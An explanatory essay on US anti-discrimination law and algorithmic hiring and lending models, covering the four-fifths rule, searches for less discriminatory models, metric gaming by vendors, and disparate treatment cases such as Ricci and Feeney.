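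Raghavan and Kim cite *Vulcan Pioneers v. New Jersey Department of Civil Service* (1985) and *M.O.C.H.A. Society v. City of Buffalo* (2012) as decisions in which a low ratio helped plaintiffs establish the first step of a disparate impact case. A low ratio was not enough in *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), *Frazier v. Consolidated Rail Corp.* (1988) or *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000), which they cite to illustrate the problem with small samples. They also cite *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001), *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2004) and *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) to show that a ratio above 0.8 does not automatically clear an employer.

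Courts put more weight on statistical significance than on the four-fifths ratio. A significance test gives the probability of a gap in selection rates at least as large as the observed one if selection were unrelated to group membership. Courts commonly use Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test and compare that probability with a cutoff such as 5%.

Raghavan and Kim illustrate the difference with two firms. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, so both have a ratio of 0.67. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still have been 0.67, with men having the lower selection rate. A firm that hires five people from ten men and ten women can never satisfy the four-fifths rule, because the closest it can get to an equal split is three to two.

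The larger firm's record is better evidence, but still not strong. By the chi-squared test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time, so the firm would fail the four-fifths rule even though the gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The ratio also depends on how selective an employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. The other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap amounts to 170 jobs per 1,000 Black applicants, compared with 5 at the selective employer. The result would also change if officials compared rejection rates, because the employer that passes rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

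With $n$ applicants in each group and an average selection rate of $s$, a gap is significant at the 5% level roughly when

$$\frac{|s_A-s_B|}{\sqrt{2s(1-s)/n}}>1.96.$$

The table shows how many applicants each example would need, along with an employer whose selection rates are nearly equal.

| Selection rates | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in percentage points | Applicants per group for significance |
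|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 10 | about 145 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 5,300 |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 17 | about 40 |
| 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 1 | about 19,200 |

The employer that hires 90% of one group and 73% of the other satisfies the four-fifths rule at any size, but the gap becomes statistically significant with about 40 applicants in each group. With enough data, even a one-point gap becomes significant, which is a risk for a vendor that screens hundreds of thousands of people. Courts therefore tend to consider both the size of a gap and its significance, with no fixed formula for combining them. For a developer who wants a number to optimize, a 0.8 threshold is much easier to program than the courts' approach.

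### Meeting the target without reducing unfairness

Most hiring models produce scores, and the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a model scores them as follows.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 300 | 100 |
| 60 to 89 | 200 | 400 |
| Below 60 | 500 | 500 |

With a cutoff of 60, half of each group passes and the ratio is 1.0. With a cutoff of 90, the rates are 30% and 10% and the ratio is 0.33. A vendor could truthfully report perfect parity at 60, but if the employer then interviewed the 400 highest scorers, 300 would be from group A and 100 from group B. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model can pass an early screening test in this way while its unequal rankings affect every later stage.

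Equal selection rates can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them capable, and a model selects 50 people from each. In group A, it picks 45 capable applicants and 5 who are not. In group B, for which it had little training data, it does no better than chance and picks 25 of each. The ratio is 1.0, but the model rejects half of the capable applicants in group B and only a tenth of those in group A. The employer will find that 90% of its recruits from group A succeed but only 50% of those from group B, and may wrongly conclude that group B has fewer capable applicants.

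A vendor can improve its ratio without changing the model, because the ratio depends on which applicants are in the test data. Suppose a model accepts half of group A and 150 of 500 people from group B, for a ratio of 0.60. If the vendor adds 100 well-qualified people from group B whom the model accepts, the rate for B rises to 250 of 600 and the ratio to 0.83. The model would still treat real applicants the same way. A vendor could also use a smaller data set, in which the same gap is less likely to be statistically significant.

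Honest vendors can also have trouble meeting the four-fifths ratio, because it depends on who applies. A model that passes with applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, and there may be no useful model that passes in both cities. It can also be unclear who counts as an applicant. If a recruiter asks a platform for the ten best candidates for a job, nobody has applied. The vendor could calculate selection rates among everyone on the platform, people in the same industry or people with suitable qualifications, and choose whichever group gives the best ratio. A regulator could try to prevent this by keeping a standard test set, but it would need recorded interviews to test models that analyze video and completed questionnaires to test models that analyze questionnaires.

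### Judging past decisions and designing future ones

A court considers how an employer's practice affected real applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, so selection rates are a reasonable place to start.

A developer who is building a model has to guess who will apply in future. But the training data contain outcomes, such as whether past employees stayed for two years, so the developer can check the model's predictions against them. Raghavan and Kim argue that a developer who tests only selection rates gives up the main advantage of testing before deployment.

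They do not object to every use of the ratio in design. Industrial psychologists have long calculated it when evaluating employment tests, but they consider it together with the test's validity and the needs of the job. An automated procedure replaces that judgement with a constraint fixed in advance. If the developer forgets to limit how heavily the model relies on where a candidate went to school, the procedure may select a model that relies on it heavily, and the developer may never learn what the alternatives were.

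Raghavan and Kim would keep tests of selection rates in audits and add three kinds of measurement:

- **Predictive validity:** how accurate the model is, measured at the cutoff the employer will use, or by the quality of the ranking if the employer will rank applicants.
- **Differential validity:** how accurate the model is within each group. This would expose the model that chose at random in group B.
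- **Calibration:** checked across groups, if the model produces scores.

The proposal avoids the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring firms to report the measurements without setting a threshold for each one. Firms would also document where their outcome data came from. Raghavan and Kim do not think passing an audit should protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because that protection would give the firm more reason to manipulate the audit.

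The added measurements are weak in one respect, because they depend on the outcomes in the training data. If managers gave women unfairly low performance reviews, a model that reproduced those reviews could look accurate and well calibrated for both sexes. The selection rates would still show the gap. This is the best argument for keeping the ratio, which also takes little effort to calculate and works where no outcome data exist. When the ratio is low, someone has to ask why the groups differ, and may find a biased record that the other measurements would have missed.

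The argument works better for investigators than for developers. A ratio of 0.6 gives an investigator a reason to examine the test, the applicants and the job, but a developer who sets 0.8 as a constraint gets a model that meets it and then has no further reason to examine them. Once developers can produce exactly 0.80 on demand, investigators also learn less from the ratio about how a model treats people.

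### The rescission of the Uniform Guidelines

The federal government is withdrawing the Guidelines, which made the ratio important. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that their validation requirements violate both Title VII and the Constitution. It argued that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related and that an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Former EEOC leaders dispute that standard, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31.

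According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The agency sent its proposal to the White House but does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. The rescission would cover only the EEOC's interpretation. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines as they see fit, according to the agenda entry.

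Employers' legal duties under Title VII would not change, because Congress never gave the EEOC power to write binding rules on what counts as discrimination. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Employers would still have to justify a disparity, but Ogletree Deakins warns that they would lose the standard method of doing so, and that courts might keep using the old validation principles. Specialists interviewed by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact and validating their tests.

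The effect on developers depends mostly on the courts. If judges adopted the Justice Department's reading, employers would have less reason to demand a ratio of 0.8 from a vendor. If judges rejected it, employers would have less guidance than before on how to prove a test valid, and might find a ratio above 0.8 an even more attractive way to avoid a dispute. Toolkits and vendor contracts can keep using the figure even if the Guidelines do not remain in force.

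In a separate proposal, the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines' recordkeeping rules too, although it must first invite public comment. Those rules require employers to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Rescinding them could matter more for measurement, because without such records an employer could not calculate its selection rates by group. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the White House had renewed its approval of the requirements in June, through June 2029. Ogletree Deakins cautions that the government corrected one approval posted that month within days, so the renewal may not have stood.

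## Business justification and the search for a less discriminatory model

An employer or lender with unequal selection rates can still win a disparate impact case by showing business necessity, and can then lose it by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. For a developer, these later steps pose a different problem from the four-fifths ratio. The developer starts with a model $f_0$ that serves the business and looks for another that narrows the gap in selection rates without losing much accuracy:

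$$\min_f\ |s_A(f)-s_B(f)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy}(f)\ge \text{accuracy}(f_0)-\varepsilon.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the company must accept. A developer who aims at the four-fifths ratio holds the ratio at 0.8 and lets accuracy fall as far as necessary, while one who looks for a less discriminatory model holds accuracy nearly constant and accepts whatever gap remains.

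In the loan example, the perfect predictor can narrow its gap only by making mistakes in one group's favour. The lender with two accurate scores, 0.9 and 0.4, can narrow its gap by approving some low scorers from both groups at random, because group B has three times as many low scorers as group A. Of every 100 low scorers it approves, 40 would repay and 60 would default, a net increase of 20 mistakes.

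| Lender | Starting point | Ratio held at 0.8 | Accuracy held within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 100% accurate, ratio 0.75 | 98% accurate, ratio 0.80 | 99% accurate, ratio 0.78 |
| Two accurate scores | 78% accurate, ratio 0.50 | 73.6% accurate, ratio 0.80 | 77% accurate, ratio 0.58 |

With no tolerance, neither lender could narrow its gap using the information it has. A lottery is also a poor basis for lending. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) rejects models that involve chance because a refused applicant could get a loan by applying again. The lender with two scores needs a different model, such as the one with equal error rates, which makes about half as many mistakes and has a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 40.

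### How much accuracy a company must give up

No statute sets how much worse a less discriminatory alternative may perform, or how much more it may cost. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it tied the definition of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that the law on that date was unclear. They infer from Congress's rejection of *Wards Cove* that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost the employer something.

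Later standards differ on how well an alternative must perform. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective," while the EEOC suggested "comparably effective" in 2023. HUD rejected equal effectiveness for housing in 2013, reasoning that many housing practices are hard to quantify. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that lenders use: a loss of one or two percentage points on the chosen performance metric, a result within the original model's confidence interval, or a result better than that of the company's previous model. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), some lenders build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one within 1–2% of the original's performance.

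### Equally accurate models that choose different people

Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of the men and three of the women would repay. Model 1 approves the three good male borrowers, one man who would default, and two of the three good female borrowers. Model 2 differs only in refusing one of the good male borrowers and approving the third good female borrower. Each model makes one wrong approval and one wrong refusal, so both are 80% accurate. Model 1 approves four men and two women, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.5, while Model 2 approves three of each, for a ratio of 1.

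Model multiplicity, the existence of many models with similar accuracy, arises because the same number of mistakes can be distributed across a population in many ways. Two runs of the same training program can produce different models because they start from different random numbers or use different samples of the data. Developers also try different inputs and settings. Black and colleagues argue that unless a model is already as accurate as its inputs allow, others of similar accuracy will decide differently about some people, and at least one of them will almost certainly have a smaller gap between groups. They don't claim the reduction will be large, since a model that makes few mistakes leaves few to redistribute.

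Multiplicity weakens the defence that a disparity is necessary for accuracy, but it also means that a person's outcome can depend on which model the lender chooses. The man whom Model 2 refuses would have repaid, and he has no loan only because the lender chose that model over an equally good one.

### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before deploying one. They argue that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups through reasonable effort. The developer is also in the best position to search, because it already trains and compares many candidates to find the most accurate one and could record each candidate's selection rates with little extra work. An applicant who sues may not have the data or the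 training code.

Under the proposal, a company defending a disparity would have to show that it had collected or estimated applicants' group membership, tested for disparities, searched for alternatives, and given reasons for when it stopped searching and which model it adopted. It would have to make any investment that paid for itself, such as buying more data that improved accuracy enough to cover the cost. A company with a larger disparity would have to spend more. The applicant could still win by producing a less discriminatory model that the company had overlooked.

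The proposal has some support in older cases. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer had to show there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described, in passing, a further step in which the worker could offer such an alternative. Black and colleagues read this as giving workers an additional option while leaving the employer's burden in place. As late as 2006, in a case against the Dial Corporation, an appeals court treated ruling out other measures as part of the employer's burden.

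The text of Title VII is a serious obstacle to a duty to search for less discriminatory models, because it requires the person who complains to demonstrate an alternative. In 2013, HUD placed the same burden on complainants in housing cases so that neither side would have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues hoped that the EEOC, HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would clarify the duty, but federal agencies have since largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. For now, such a duty would have to come from courts or states.

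Their main practical evidence comes from Upstart, an online lender that voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities. On Upstart's own metric, these alternatives performed within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original model's score. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether an alternative was good enough. The work took almost two years, and Upstart replaced the model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

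Black and colleagues see the delay as a reason the company itself should search for a less discriminatory model. But the dispute was over the tolerance, and a duty to search would not have resolved it.

Sceptics also doubt that the reductions would be worthwhile and object that a search has no natural end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed." Another objection is that comparing models by race is unlawful. Black and colleagues disagree because no individual decision depends on the applicant's race.

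### Why measured performance cannot settle a case

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that even if a plaintiff produces an alternative model, no measurements on existing data can establish that it is a real improvement. A court can measure selection rates on actual applicants, because a lender knows whom its deployed model approved. But repayment data on those applicants would be late and incomplete, so the court would have to measure accuracy on the older data the lender used to develop its model.

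A plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid and approves everyone in the new data. As long as no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, even though it would be useless for lending.

A court would reject such a blatant trick, but it could not exclude every model that memorizes its data, because some ordinary methods also fit their training data perfectly. Developers guard against memorization by testing on data they have held back, but by the time of a trial, both sides may have seen all the data.

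Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its projected performance. It must be reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap. That judgement depends partly on the model's complexity. If a lender with little data used a simple model, a plaintiff's complex neural network might beat it on every available measurement and still do worse on new applicants.

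The choice of data also affects whether a company is to blame. Two models may look identical before launch, and the company may learn only from later applicants that the one it rejected has a smaller gap. Holding the company liable on that evidence would punish it for something it could not have known, but ignoring the evidence would leave the worse model in use. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, but they suggest that data from before deployment are the better basis for judging past conduct, while all the data should inform which model the company uses next.

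### Limits on what a search can find

A company might argue that it cannot close the gap because its groups differ in their true rates of repayment. Laufer and colleagues calculated when that is correct. They measure a model's usefulness as $U=\text{TPR}-\lambda\,\text{FPR}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on wrong approvals. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of people who would repay and default, and $p_A>p_B$ the repayment rates. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists exactly when the original model's usefulness is no more than

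$$U^*=1-\min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_B}{n_-}\right)(p_A-p_B).$$

In the loan example with $\lambda=1$, this gives $U^*=1-\frac{1000}{1400}\times0.2\approx0.86$. The model with two scores has a usefulness of 0.57 and the one with equal error rates has 0.75, so in principle each has an equally useful alternative with no gap. Only a model with a usefulness above 0.86 could be defended on the ground that parity is mathematically impossible at that level of usefulness. But the alternative may be impossible to build, because the theorem allows rules that depend on who will repay, which a lender cannot know in advance.

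Finding the best alternative can also take too much computation. Laufer and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This applies to finding the exact minimum disparity. When the population's characteristics are known, an efficient method can get as close to that minimum as the user likes, so a company could protect itself if courts ignored trivial improvements. Companies only have samples of the population, so this protection is partly theoretical.

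The researchers also tested a simple search on two public data sets: Adult, which is used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and German Credit, which has 1,000 borrowers. For each method they trained 10,000 models, varying only the random numbers or the sample of training data. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these models, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and tested it on separate data.

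On the Adult dataset, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and between 0.6 and 1.0 for random forests. Usefulness rose slightly for random forests but fell for logistic regression. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little initial disparity, the search produced no significant reduction.

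The search often missed the model with the smallest gap on the test data. It found that model between 30% and 73% of the time on Adult, depending on the method, but only between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time on German Credit, about the same as picking one of 100 models at random. A company that searches honestly will therefore reject models that later prove fairer. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence against the company, but this would be fair only if the company's records showed at the time that the model had a clear advantage. Otherwise companies would have a reason to search less or keep no records.

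### Searching by optimization

Training models at random and comparing them is inefficient. Gillis and colleagues instead search all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff. Their program minimizes a chosen disparity while limiting two kinds of error:

$$\min_f\ \Delta(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FNR}(f)\le\text{FNR}(f_0)+\varepsilon_1,\quad \text{FPR}(f)\le\text{FPR}(f_0)+\varepsilon_2.$$

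The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. Gillis and colleagues limit both the FNR and the false positive rate because a limit on overall accuracy would let a model replace cheap mistakes with expensive ones. For example, the lottery lowered the two-score lender's accuracy by one point but raised its false positive rate from 20% to 30%. If a default costs the lender three times what it earns on a repaid loan, the lottery would therefore cut its profit by about a fifth.

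An exhaustive search can also show that no better linear model exists for the data, which would help a lender defend itself, whereas a random search could miss one.

The researchers ran 18 audits on three public data sets, with two types of original model and three economic conditions. They used 60% of each data set to train the original model, 20% to search for an alternative and 20% to test it. In most audits, they measured the gap in false negative rates between men and women. In the audits using data from the credit-scoring company FICO, they compared people with short and long credit files. The program found an alternative in all 18 audits and, within an hour, proved it optimal in 14. In one FICO audit, the gap fell from 13.9% to 3.3%.

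On the test data, the gap still shrank in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on error were less reliable. In all 12 audits of FICO and German Credit data, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the original did. In one German Credit audit, the share rose from 34% to 62%. That search used only about 200 people, few enough for a model to fit their peculiarities. A lender shown these figures could reasonably refuse the alternative. Gillis and colleagues treat a model found this way as a reason for the lender to revisit its development process rather than as a model to deploy.

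In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction to linear models and asked how much disparity any rule could eliminate within a given tolerance. If an applicant has probability $p$ of repaying, reversing the most accurate decision about that applicant adds $|2p-1|$ expected mistakes, which is 0.1 at $p=0.55$ but 0.9 at $p=0.95$. To equalize selection rates with the fewest added mistakes, a lender would reverse the most uncertain decisions first, refusing borderline applicants in the favoured group and approving them in the other. Despite the general hardness result, a computer can find the optimum quickly by sorting applicants, because it can change each decision separately and every reversal within a group closes the gap by the same amount.

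On the German Credit dataset and a set of 184,308 health records, this approach eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the Adult dataset, eliminating the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Choosing at random among equally accurate rules reduced the gap much less. With a two-point tolerance in accuracy on German Credit, the fairest of about 40 random rules would cut the gap by 46%.

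These are upper bounds on what a developer could achieve. The optimal rule takes each person's group into account, and ordinary training might never produce it. Dai and colleagues also found that, as data sets grow, nearly all the rules that stay within a limit on loss lose as much as the limit allows. A company that permits a two-point loss and picks among those rules at random should therefore expect to lose two points.

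The same experiments measured how many individuals a change of model affects. With a two-point tolerance, an average rule reversed 12% of the decisions in German Credit. The optimal rule had reversed 11.6% of the decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men when it eliminated the gap in that dataset. Dai and colleagues regard such differences as a possible unfairness, because women's results depend more on an arbitrary choice of model. This objection is weaker for the optimal rule, which reverses decisions about the disadvantaged group only in that group's favour, though the men refused as a result have a stronger objection than the women do.

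*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that developers compare different model families as well as versions within each family, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

### When a search may stop

Hays and colleagues address the objection that a search could continue forever. A company should keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity from training another model is worth the cost. The company does not know that expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit on it from the models it has already trained.

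The limit is the product of the largest possible improvement and the chance that the next model improves at all. Without further assumptions, the largest possible improvement is the whole of the smallest gap found so far, $u$. After $t>1$ models, the chance of beating that gap is at most

$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)},$$

and this holds at every stage of the search at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The company can therefore check after every model without invalidating the guarantee. For $\delta=0.05$, the chance is at most about 7.4% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, one more model will reduce it by no more than 0.74 points on average in the first case and 0.1 points in the second.

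The guarantee assumes that the company repeats the same training procedure without adapting it to earlier results. Because the company measures gaps only on a sample, the guarantee also assumes that smaller measured gaps do not tend to be less exaggerated than larger ones.

The researchers tested the rule on the Adult dataset, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York, using three types of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. Gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points among models whose accuracy varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule usually stopped training tens of models after the ideal point, and later still with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.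 Each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

At that price, a company can't cite cost as a reason not to retrain a simple model a few hundred times. Commercial lenders may have millions of records, which would make training more expensive and probably make the retrained models more similar. The certificate also covers only the procedure that the company repeated, so a company could correctly certify that further retraining would not narrow the gap even if a different input or target would have halved it.

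### How selective testing manufactures fairness

A developer who searches many models can exaggerate how much the search reduced disparity. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap in selection rates of 10 percentage points between two groups, and the developer measures each model on a separate sample of 500 people per group. With selection rates near 50%, each measurement has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 2 points on average, so the developer can report that the search removed four-fifths of the disparity, but the chosen model's gap will be about 10 points on new data. If the developer tests all the models on the same people, the errors are partly correlated and the exaggeration is smaller.

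*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names the practice after p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and publish the one that appears significant. A developer who sincerely picks the best-looking model gets the same inflated figure as one who intends to deceive. Laufer and colleagues warn that a plaintiff with data from after deployment could do the same, picking from many models that had looked identical the one that happened to have a smaller gap.

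A developer can also choose among measures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes companies that report the fairness metrics a model passes and leave out those it fails, and gives Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as the most famous case. The example is debatable, because no imperfect tool can pass every measure when base rates differ. A company misleads readers only if it presents one result as proof of fairness in general. Gillis and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, since a lender could choose a disparity measure for which no alternative exists.

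The basic protection is to test the chosen model on data not used in the search. Black and colleagues want companies to test reductions in disparity as rigorously as they test accuracy. Auditors can also correct for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) develops this approach for audits of many subgroups. Neither protects against a developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results, so the company would have to commit to its measures, groups and tolerance before the search.

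### What counts as business need

All of these searches accept the company's own definition of good performance. Each requirement a company adds to that definition reduces the number of models that qualify, so a company could define its needs so narrowly that a search finds no alternative. Black and colleagues would therefore make companies justify the definition in court. Profit is not always a sufficient justification. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against the car-loan businesses of Honda and Toyota over dealers' interest-rate markups, it proposed alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' revenue.

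The definition also influences who is made worse off by narrowing the gap. Suppose the lender with two scores switches to the model with equal error rates, which approves 750 people in A and 600 in B. The lender could then reach demographic parity either by approving 150 randomly chosen people it had refused in B or by refusing 150 randomly chosen people it had approved in A. As before, one unit of profit is what the lender earns on a repaid loan, and a default costs three units.

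| Lender's rule | Mistakes | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with two scores | 440 | 720 |
| Model with equal error rates | 230 | 990 |
| The same, with 150 more approvals in B | 335 | 630 |
| The same, with 150 more refusals in A | 368 | 864 |

If business need means matching the original model's accuracy, the lender can acceptably reach parity by approving more people in B or by refusing more people in A, and approving more people in B produces fewer mistakes. If it means matching the original profit, only refusing more people in A is acceptable, although this creates no additional loans for people in B. If it means the best accuracy available, the lender can choose the model with equal error rates, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates.

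The lender can also stop there if the search minimizes differences in the false negative rate, as in the experiments by Gillis and colleagues, because that difference is already zero. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) criticizes traditional searches for considering only whether groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Gillis and colleagues report that Caro and Nelson propose combining that comparison with differences in error. Closing the approval gap by refusing good borrowers would then improve a lender's score less.

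A company's choice of target variable, the outcome its model predicts, can matter more than any of this. Black and colleagues describe models trained on American tax records to select returns for audit. Changing the target from whether a taxpayer had cheated to how much money an audit would recover reduced the disparity without any new data. The searches by Laufer and colleagues and by Gillis and colleagues hold the target fixed, so they could not have found this improvement.

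If the target is biased, the accuracy requirement favors models that reproduce the bias. Suppose 60 of 100 female employees perform well but their managers record only 45 of them as doing so. Measured against those records, a model that reproduces them exactly is 100% accurate, while one that correctly identifies all 60 is only 85% accurate. A search that allows accuracy to fall by at most two points would reject the correct model. A plaintiff would have to challenge the target when the company offers its business justification.

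## Whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

A developer who searches for a less discriminatory model leaves a record of why it chose one model over another. The reason may be that the chosen model selects more women or more Black applicants. A man or a white applicant whom that model rejects could use the record in a lawsuit, with an argument like this:

1. A developer who prefers a model because it selects more members of a group acts because of that group's race or sex.
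2. Acting for that reason is disparate treatment.
3. Companies that reduce disparate impact therefore make themselves liable for disparate treatment.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts a version of this argument for race. Its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines reasoned that even a neutral rule intentionally discriminates against the group it disadvantages if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts applied that reasoning to every correction, most methods computer scientists have proposed for reducing disparities would be unlawful. The Supreme Court has not gone that far, and its decisions protect some methods better than others.

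### Helping one group and harming another

The leading case on discriminatory purpose is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, which kept many women out because veterans were overwhelmingly male. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on a group, so foreseeing those effects is not enough.

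*Feeney* protects a developer who picks the most accurate model while knowing that it will reject more women. It gives less protection to a developer who searches for a model with a smaller gap between groups, because that aim refers directly to race or sex, while Massachusetts's aim was to help veterans. When places are limited, it is unclear whether a developer can intend to help group B without intending to harm group A.

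That question arose in a dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia. In 2019 its students were 71.5% Asian American. The school board then replaced an admissions process based on standardized tests with one that reserved places for each middle school equal to 1.5% of its eighth-grade class. The new process also gave applicants credit for attending a middle school that had previously sent few students. Evaluators did not see applicants' names, race or sex. A group of parents sued, arguing that a plan to admit more Black and Hispanic students was necessarily a plan to admit fewer Asian Americans. A trial judge agreed, but a Fourth Circuit majority reversed the decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023).

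The majority first found no disparate impact on Asian American applicants. It compared success rates across groups under the new policy, instead of comparing one group's results before and after the change. In 2021 Asian American students made up 48.6% of applicants and received 54.4% of offers, while Black students made up 10% of applicants and received 7.9% of offers. A Black applicant's chance of an offer was therefore about 0.71 times an Asian American applicant's, so the policy that the parents called racial balancing would have failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants.

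The majority also held that the parents could not have shown intent. Under *Feeney*, the board's awareness that its policy might reduce offers to Asian Americans did not amount to a purpose of harming them. Of the two holdings, this is the one that would help a developer, but it is less secure because the court had already said that the lack of impact was enough to decide the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024). Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and called the appeals court's understanding of intent "patently incorrect and dangerous." Declining a case sets no precedent, so the appeals court's ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Fourth Circuit's five states.

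A developer's choice of objective can make the "because of" argument easier or harder to bring. A program that minimizes $|s_A-s_B|$ rewards a model as much for refusing more people in A as for accepting more people in B. The lender with equal error rates could reach parity either way. If it refused more people in A, one of them could say that it turned her down in order to lower her group's approval rate, which is close to what *Feeney* forbids. If the lender raised $s_B$ and left $s_A$ alone, nobody in A would have that complaint. An employer filling a fixed number of jobs cannot do the same, because hiring more people in B means hiring fewer in A.

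### Ricci and the timing of a correction

In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. An employer may discard results for this reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A pass-rate ratio far below 0.8 did not meet that standard by itself. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

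The claim that acting on a group's results is disparate treatment therefore has real support, but *Ricci* limits it. An employer with strong enough evidence has a defence, and Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. A developer who compares models on old data before anyone applies is doing something similar. An employer that scores its current applicants, dislikes the ratio and switches models before making offers is much closer to what New Haven did. Finishing that round of hiring and using the new model in the next one would be safer, unless the evidence against the old model is strong.

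The full argument also conflicts with the text of Title VII. An employer can lose a disparate impact case by refusing to adopt an alternative with less impact. If adopting the alternative were always disparate treatment, the employer would break the law either way. The argument therefore makes more sense as a challenge to the disparate impact provisions than as an interpretation of them. The Court in *Ricci* did not decide whether those provisions are constitutional, and Justice Scalia predicted in a separate opinion that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

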